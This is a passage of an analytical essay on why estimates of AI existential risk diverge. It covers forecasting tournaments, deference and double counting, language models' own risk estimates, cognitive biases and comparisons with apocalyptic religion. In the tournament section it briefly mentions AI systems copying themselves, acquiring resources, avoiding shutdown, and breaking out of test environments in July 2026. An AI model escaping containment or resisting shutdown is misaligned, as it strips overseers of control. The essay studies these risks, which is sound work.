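Sempere himself put the risk of doom at about 10%, and thought that estimates of 70% or 80% for a catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably wrong. His argument about uneven effort can't show by itself that those estimates are wrong. People have also put far more work into arguments for evolution than into arguments against it, and, as one of his colleagues pointed out, they were right. An uneven search is a reason to trust the apparent balance of arguments less, but how much less depends on what an equally thorough search on the other side would find.

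### Repetition and deference

People who work on AI risk hear the main arguments so often that they can easily count one more than once. Suppose someone starts at 5% and meets an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 in a book, then in an interview with the book's author, then over dinner with a friend who has read it. If they count it each time, their odds become

(1 / 19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 / 19

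which is a probability of 59% instead of 14%. Few people would do this deliberately, but it is hard to remember how much a familiar argument has already moved you, and each new version usually comes with a fresh example that makes it feel like a new reason.

People also base their estimates partly on one another's. In a reply to Sempere, an 80,000 Hours employee writing in a personal capacity described finding the arguments of people with high estimates fairly persuasive and partly deferring to them because they know a lot about AI. The employee then lowered the result for reasons like Sempere's and ended up near 5%. This is a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but someone who later counts that 5% as a separate opinion will count some of the original experts twice. The employee also worried that routinely discounting high estimates gives the people who make them a reason to exaggerate.

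Karger recalled an expert in the tournament who based a forecast on the figures in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. A superforecaster objected that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two made no further progress. The objection was too strong, because the judgement of someone who has spent years on a subject is some evidence. But if ten experts take their number from Ord, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his estimate.

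One remedy is to report two numbers, one from a person's own reasoning and one that also takes account of what others think. Scott Alexander discusses a version of this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and found it awkward that both of the tournament's groups gave much lower estimates. He considered acting on a lower figure while still telling people his original one, so that they wouldn't count the same opinions twice. He eventually moved to 20–25%. If he was averaging his 33% with the experts' 3%, he gave the experts about 27% to 43% of the weight.

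Language models are an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of estimates from human researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

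The models' agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had reached such similar answers separately, because the models were trained on much of the same writing. That writing probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models' median also lies between the human researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16%, roughly where a summary of the published figures might end up.

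Kauk also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. A typical model at the cheap end gave an estimate of 7%, and one at the expensive end gave 13%. That might reflect better reasoning about AI, but a more capable model may also have memorized more of what people have written about AI risk. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, and no higher. Someone who reads that experts say 5–10% and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion may well get an answer based on those same expert estimates.

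Agreement can also come from social pressure. Sempere noticed that people's estimates often rise after they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives. He suspects that leaving their normal surroundings makes people more open to new ideas, true or not. He quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that ran workshops on better reasoning. The co-founder, who had since left, wrote that one aim of the workshops, usually hidden, was to make people scared of AI risk and perhaps recruit them for work like MIRI's.

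The reader who had defended the communities' arguments had attended two of these workshops and found neither dishonest. In that reader's experience, the wider culture puts more pressure on people to give lower estimates, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. These accounts are all personal recollections. People who move to the Bay Area often do so to work on AI, so some may also have raised their estimates because of what they learned on the job.

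### Why debate did not close the gap

If the experts' higher estimates came mainly from knowledge that the superforecasters lacked, a long discussion should have brought the two groups' estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its tournament partly to test this. Participants first made forecasts in private, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers. They voted for their teammates' most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. A correct prediction of extinction can't be rewarded after the event, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

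The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger gave even this change little weight, since news about AI could have caused some of it.

Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he couldn't get superforecasters who thought recent progress was hype to look at it closely. Another participant described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and often waited so long for a reply, more than a week, that they had forgotten the details. ChatGPT had not yet come out,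 so McCluskey also had less evidence to point to than he would have a year later. But when the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, most still didn't want to change their answers.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering reason, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. This fits the explanation, but people who spend their time among others who share their fears would probably also overestimate how common those fears are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential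 Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives little reason to think the superforecasters were better judges, since it found them and the experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a single subject and 22 people, the ones whose answers were much closer together when they considered the next 1,000 years. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy or others in effective altruism. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

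Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over two months, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Moving someone from 0.10% to 25% would take a likelihood ratio of about 333, but the sceptics' odds rose by a factor of only 1.2. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. The institute had also picked people for their strong disagreement, and groups chosen that way tend to drift a little towards the middle anyway.

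The best evidence against a simple version of the knowledge explanation is that the sceptics didn't change their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so the sceptics knew the case for catastrophe and still didn't believe it. This distinguishes them from Field's respondents, some of whom might have become worried if they had learned more. The concerned group also heard some of the best available objections, and its estimate stayed more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'.

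Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). They disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap between their extinction estimates, because they also disagreed about an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics gave that a 1% chance and the concerned group 32%.

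The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator such as METR concluding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. On average, the participants expected that learning whether it had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. The break-ins of July 2026 don't settle whether AI systems can do all this, because getting out of a test environment is much easier than surviving a determined attempt at shutdown.

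These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a prediction of rapid extinction needs very strong evidence. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. This group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

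In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with the same prior probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge between them. These two groups don't seem to have had the same priors, so their failure to agree doesn't prove that either side reasoned badly. Different priors also make selection stronger. If a person's general outlook largely decides whether the case for catastrophe sounds convincing, people who hear the case will join or leave according to the outlook they already had.

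Both groups said that their peers changing their minds by 2030 was one of the things most likely to change their own. The institute thinks the more likely reason is that they would see a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though some may just want to agree with their friends. If everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, either group could keep its present estimate long after the evidence has changed.

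## Can bias also make people underrate the risk?

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes mistakes that psychologists had measured in everyday judgement and discusses how they might affect people's thinking about the end of the world. Yudkowsky used several of them to answer a question he often heard: if the danger is real, why aren't more people doing something about it?

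### Availability, scope neglect and bystanders

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A later study found that such errors closely followed what newspapers reported. Yudkowsky expected people to underrate the chance of human extinction because nobody remembers one. His closest evidence was about floods. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and seem to treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst that can happen. When dams stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up.

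Availability can also raise an estimate of risk. People in the 1978 study greatly overestimated rare causes of death. An AI takeover has never happened, but anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture one. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the films as if they were documentaries. Availability is therefore a reason to expect errors in people's estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't show whether those estimates are too low or too high.

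Scope neglect means caring roughly as much about a small harm as about a far larger one. In a 1993 study, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to cover oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people imagine one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how that image makes them feel.

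People do the same with human deaths. When researchers described a risk from chlorinated drinking water as 600 times larger, people offered only four times as much to remove it. If payments follow a simple power law, that result implies

payment ∝ deaths^0.22

By this rule, people would pay only about 2.6 times as much to prevent the deaths of all 8 billion people as to prevent a disaster that kills 100 million. A study of tap water isn't reliable at that scale, but it suggests that people's concern may grow much more slowly than the number of deaths. Scope neglect affects how much people care about an outcome, not how likely they think it is, so it could explain why someone with a p(doom) of 10% does nothing about it, but not why someone else has a p(doom) of 0.1%.

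The bystander effect is people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came into a room. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time. Groups of three reported it 38% of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Each person leaves the job to the others, and also takes their calm faces as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thought people might respond to existential risks in the same way, looking around to see whether anyone else was worried.

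Outside the laboratory, bystanders often do intervene. A study of security camera footage of 219 public fights and arguments in three countries found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. Looking to others can also spread alarm. A newcomer who sees worried faces at an AI safety conference may learn as little about the actual danger as they would from calm ones.

In experiments, people who learn that a technology has large benefits often conclude that its risks are small, though the two facts have no logical connection. Yudkowsky wrote that he had noticed this bias in himself. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the most good from AI and felt no anxiety about it. People who find a chatbot useful every day may make the same mistake, though Yudkowsky had no experiment on AI to show it.

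### The warning about detailed stories

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky explained the conjunction fallacy and warned that in forecasting "every added detail is an extra burden". He admitted that he had made up overly detailed scenarios. He had also given a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and in the chapter he called that figure complete gibberish. So he understood the problem almost twenty years before he and Soares wrote the story of Sable.

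He pointed out that reassuring arguments can also be too detailed. Someone may argue that a technology is safe because a treaty will control it, inspectors will catch any cheating, a defence will be ready in time, and so on. If safety depends on seven such safeguards and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold is only about 48%. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, so a plausible list of safeguards can make them feel much safer than they are.

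Overconfidence is another problem for both sides. In one experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. This is a reason to doubt both Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% for Carlsmith's argument and the idea that anyone can be 98% sure of extinction. Yudkowsky warned readers against using such findings only on their opponents, and advised them to refute a person's factual errors before diagnosing the psychology behind them, because believing almost any unwelcome truth will look like the result of some known bias.

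### Pressure to sound calm

People may also keep quiet about a danger they believe in. On the web page for its May 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it had kept the statement short to overcome this. Hundreds of experts signed it, as we'd expect if many had been afraid of looking alarmist on their own, but some of them, like Bengio, had already been speaking out. Geoffrey Hinton gave a clearer example that month when he said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

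Coxon's claim that executives privately admit to fears they soften for the press is weaker evidence because nobody can check it. The pressure did not silence everyone in September 2026. Hubinger spoke up while still working at Anthropic, and so did Paul Christiano. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

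People paid to build AI have a reason to believe it is safe, but there is little direct evidence that their pay biases their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents the institute's regular expert panel, reports no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of computer scientists, economists or policy professionals. However, the forecasts were mainly about AI progress, and someone can judge honestly how fast AI is improving while avoiding thinking about its consequences.

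In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The experts' financial interests might explain that gap, but the superforecasters, few of whom presumably make their living from AI, were even more optimistic, at 69.8%.

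Some critics think the incentive is to overstate the risk instead. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) the AI industry's favourite statistic and argues that it distracts from what the industry is really doing. Both suspicions could be right about different people. A chief executive may gain from suggesting that the company's product could end the world, while an engineer may need to believe that it won't to go to work. A study that tracked people's estimates as they joined and left AI companies would be a good test, but nobody seems to have published one.

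### How far forecasters underestimated AI

If people tend to underrate unfamiliar technology, this should show up in forecasts that others can already check. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions to be settled from its 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually went on to do:

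| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were much further off. Multiplying the ratios from the four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That overstates their advantage, because all four results mostly reflect a single surprise, how fast language models improved. Counting that surprise once gives a ratio nearer 3 to 1.

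The experts did worse than the superforecasters on devices that pull carbon dioxide out of the air. They expected these devices to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts seem to expect more from the technologies they study, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

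Forecasts of AI progress were still too slow in 2026. The expert panel's median forecasts in the spring implied that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours, with an 80% success rate. METR announced a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

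Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress even in forecasting, their own field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives 2028 as their median date for AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting test, earlier than the experts' 2030. By July 2026, several models had matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

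Not all forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, which counts against dismissing their forecasts as marketing. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though Lifland and Kokotajlo have since raised that figure. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares earlier forecasts by 352 AI researchers with what had happened about six years later, and concludes that overall they had been "just right". Todd also thinks most forecasters were correct to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

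### Why faster progress need not mean more danger

A person's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly

P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe | such AI)

Surprises about AI's abilities mainly raise the first factor, the chance that highly capable AI is developed. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically important field by 2100. If they became certain of it, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all of their disagreement with the worried group was about the second factor, the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, which benchmark scores don't measure.

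Speed may also matter to the second factor. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2060, researchers have 30 fewer years to work on alignment, and governments have 30 fewer to write laws. Someone who thinks humanity most needs time should therefore become more worried, but someone who expects AI to be easy to align, or who thinks extra decades of theory wouldn't help, has less reason to. Between 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters on the panel raised their expectations of AI's importance by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, but most still expected its effect to be good.

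The institute also compared participants' short-run forecasting accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the best forecasters had been the most worried, that would have been a reason to share their worry. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with judging superintelligence.

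Forecasters who have predicted AI's technical progress well may still misjudge the risk of catastrophe, because that risk will depend partly on how companies and governments behave. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters in the AI risk communities have done much better on AI's technical abilities than on politics, economics or culture. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, for example, was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about the rest.

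### The end of the world has never come

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because others have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. For example, the followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844.

This record is a good reason to ignore the mere fact that somebody predicts doom. People make such predictions in both safe and dangerous times, so a new one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely raise or lower an estimate of the risk. That ratio has no bearing on the person's arguments.

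Laplace's rule of succession could be used to turn this record into a probability. After n failures in a row, it gives the next attempt a 1 in n + 2 chance of success, so after 200 failed prophecies the next would have a chance of about 0.5%. That is well below most AI experts' estimates of catastrophe, though slightly above the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI. But the rule treats all the predictions as alike, and a prediction based on the Book of Daniel has little in common with one based on how companies train neural networks.

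The best-known reply is that nobody could be alive to observe a correct prediction of extinction. The record would contain only failures however dangerous the world was. In 2010 Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" (from the Greek word for human, with no connection to the company). Suppose some kind of disaster had a chance P of striking in the past, and people would have survived it with a chance Q. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with such a disaster is

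PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

| Chance that the disaster struck (P) | Chance of surviving it (Q) | Share of surviving histories that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The reply is weaker than it looks, because survival can still be evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they had missed on purpose. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued on related grounds that the anthropic shadow doesn't bias the historical record at all. If he is right, humanity's long survival is evidence against a high natural rate of extinction. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated from our species' 200,000 years that this rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a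 year. But computers didn't exist for nearly all of that time, so the calculation can't be used to estimate the risk from AI.

The table also suggests a way round the problem, which is to count near misses and smaller disasters. People nearly always survive these, so the record of them is almost complete. In October 1962 Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, is said to have talked its captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a Soviet warning of incoming missiles was false. War might not have followed if either man had acted differently, but decades without a nuclear war look less reassuring to someone who knows about these events.

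Some predictions of disaster prove too pessimistic even when smaller disasters are counted. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer.

For AI, the best record of this kind is a survey of forecasts for 2025, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Three-quarters of the 421 participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Yet the participants gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year. OpenAI did raise it, so their forecast was too low, though the rating measures what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone has done it. They also expected 2% of Americans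 to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, and the figure was about 0.6%.

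## Is this a form of apocalyptic religion, and would that matter?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci identifies three main elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would escape death by copying their minds into computers. Geraci's claim is about the structure of the story, so it makes little difference that the people who tell it are mostly atheists. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views.

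The anthropologist Beth Singler has compared Roko's basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment far outweigh anything they give up by believing. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she and Fraser Watts say that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project, one that looks forward to a total transformation of the world. They point out that AI's ultimate goal, a machine as intelligent as a person, always seems to lie in the future.

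Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the more political argument that the race to build AGI grew out of an ideological movement and its promise of utopia. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the movement's seven linked ideologies: transhumanism (using technology to improve human bodies and minds), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (making the far future a leading moral priority). In *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and Russian Cosmism.

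Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the TESCREAL label tells us anything. It can't explain why someone fears AI, because it fits Yudkowsky equally well in 1996, when he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and now, when he wants governments to forbid it. It may explain his constant belief that superintelligence will determine everything that comes after it. But the fear is older than the movement. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

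### Testing the parallels

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a six-step pattern in stories about the end of the world: discontent with the present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot says both Christian belief and AI "doomer" writing follow this pattern. Thelot's examples of a rescue include scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids sometimes hit the Earth, so a warning can follow this pattern and still be correct.

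The closest parallel with apocalyptic religion is the expectation of a break in history, after which nothing will be the same. Good's intelligence explosion is such a break, and *AI 2027* dates it to a specific month. But many people who worry about AI expect slower change, and Carlsmith's six-step argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

The choice between salvation and destruction, with little in between, describes Yudkowsky and Soares's view fairly well. It fits others in the field less well, such as Greenblatt and Christiano, whose estimates leave plenty of room for futures that are neither paradise nor extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's view also differs from the Book of Revelation, which is good news for believers because God destroys a wicked world and gives them a better one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the catastrophe spares nobody, and people can avoid it by not building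 the machine.

Apocalyptic groups often believe that a few people understand what is coming while everyone else carries on as usual. *AGI Ruin* has some of this tone, especially where Yudkowsky explains why others disagree with him. But knowing about instrumental convergence wouldn't save anyone from an engineered plague. Roko's basilisk is the exception, because it would spare those who had helped to build it, but few readers accepted that argument. The informed few also don't all belong to one circle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI, and neither came to AI risk through LessWrong.

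The communities have founding texts. LessWrong users still recommend that newcomers read the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky, and many people know *Superintelligence* by its examples. Readers also dispute these texts publicly. Christiano, for example, listed 27 disagreements with *AGI Ruin*. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the effective altruism forum, suggests that unnoticed religious narratives may have led Toby Ord to overrate AI relative to dangers such as climate change. Dissent alone doesn't distinguish these communities from a religion, since Christians have disagreed about the Book of Revelation for most of two thousand years. Published corrections are a better sign that the communities differ from one. Yudkowsky called one of his forecasts complete gibberish, and Carlsmith roughly doubled his estimate of the risk within a year.

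A sense of urgency is the least informative parallel, because every warning with a deadline has it, including a hurricane warning.

The claims also differ in form. William Miller did not give a probability for Christ's return in 1844 or say that people could prevent it. Most people who warn about AI give a probability, and many attach conditions. Some, like Yudkowsky and Soares, give one so high that it works much like a prophecy, but even their forecast depends on somebody building superintelligence with something like current methods.

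Geraci's original comparison to apocalyptic religion suits the hopeful writers of the 1990s better than it suits MIRI today. Moravec and Kurzweil promised a new world and new bodies, whereas MIRI mostly asks people to stop developing more powerful AI.

### Where a belief came from

Thelot concludes from the similarities that policymakers needn't give the warnings much weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they reveal. In *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, Wallens (2026) similarly uses the TESCREAL account to argue that warnings from technology companies and their former employees hide a reactionary political project. Wallens asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. It is fair to ask a chief executive this, but it is a poor objection to MIRI, which wants the companies to stop.

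Both writers risk the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The history of the Big Bang theory shows why this is a mistake. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the idea because of its real resemblance to the Book of Genesis. Most physicists accepted the theory after astronomers in the 1960s found the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind.

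The origin of a belief does matter when someone is relying on the believers' judgement. If B is the fact that a group of people believe in some danger, the weight of their opinion is

P(B | the danger is real) / P(B | the danger is not real)

Suppose a reader puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%, then learns that a group of thoughtful people expect one. If the reader gives their opinion a likelihood ratio of 4, the estimate rises to about 17%. The reader then discovers that these people would have expected a catastrophe whatever the facts about AI were, perhaps because they had lost a religion and wanted another. The ratio falls to 1 and the estimate returns to 5%. It falls no further, because people who would believe something either way provide no evidence for or against it. Any arguments they gave still have to be judged separately.

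So the useful question is whether these communities' beliefs respond to evidence. The best reason to think Yudkowsky's don't is Collier's objection that he expected disaster from hand-written AI as well as from trained AI. His one complete change of mind, from hope to fear, came from reasoning about AI rather than observing it. The wider communities look more responsive. Some worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project lowered their risk estimates when politicians began to take notice, and Scott Alexander lowered his after seeing other forecasters' numbers.

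The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. If someone would call any warning about AI religious, however good the evidence for it, we learn nothing about AI from their dismissal either.

### When the flood didn't come

Failed dates are a good test of a belief, because one that survives any missed deadline probably never depended on the facts. For decades the best-known evidence on failed prophecies was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group had spread so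 much light that God had called off the flood, and her followers, who had avoided publicity, began trying to win converts. In 1957, Festinger used the case in a book about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. He argued that people who have given up a great deal for a belief may defend it harder after it fails, and look for converts to reassure themselves.

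Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this story with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. The physician Charles Laughead, one of Martin's closest followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine in September, although *When Prophecy Fails* says apparently nobody printed it. The researchers' notes describe Laughead and others working hard to persuade five visiting teenagers that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved. The group dissolved soon after the prophecy failed. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Followers later collected her teachings in 24 volumes, none of which defends or describes the prediction.

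The researchers also helped to cause what they reported. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He came back and said his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and began writing the message about the light. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

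Kelly overstates slightly when he calls every major claim in the book false. Some members held to the new message for several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the failure. Kelly had already argued that only the specific prophecy counts, since many people believed in flying saucers without Martin's influence. The theory of dissonance also does not depend on this one case. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a *Psychology Today* column reposted by QOSHE, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones write that thousands of experiments have tested the theory, and that it never implied that belief always grows stronger after a failure or stays stronger permanently.

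Other groups mostly behaved as Martin's actually did. Neither a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group nor a 1983 study of a Baha'i group found the surge in recruiting predicted in Festinger's book. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common result of a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find and study. He also argues that groups do better after a failure if they based the prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on one leader's revelations.

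A comment in LessWrong's discussion of Kelly's work, *debunking when prophecy fails*, notes that Yudkowsky had relied on the 1956 book in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", where he argued that doubters leave first after a failure, so the remaining group becomes more extreme. Another point raised in the discussion is that, if Kelly is right, Festinger ironically behaved much as his own theory says people do, because he made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned successfully to spread the theory.

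### Missed dates for AI

Geraci (2024) observes in *Religion among Robots* that people have been predicting the imminent arrival of human-level AI since the middle of the twentieth century. The AI risk communities have missed dates too. Around 2001, the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it never built one. The institute dropped the date and the plan but kept the belief that superintelligence would come and would matter enormously. It didn't claim that the AI had arrived invisibly, unlike some of Miller's followers, who decided that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven in 1844.

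That is uncomfortably close to what Martin did when she gave up her belief in the flood but kept her belief in the aliens. The difference is that AI systems went on to write software and prove famous theorems, while no saucers have landed. The missed date was a good reason to trust the institute less about timing, and perhaps about its own abilities, but it had little bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

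Recent forecasts don't show the pattern that would support Singler and Watts's comparison, a date that always stays the same distance away. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people 13 years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 did. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later and then earlier again as new results came in.

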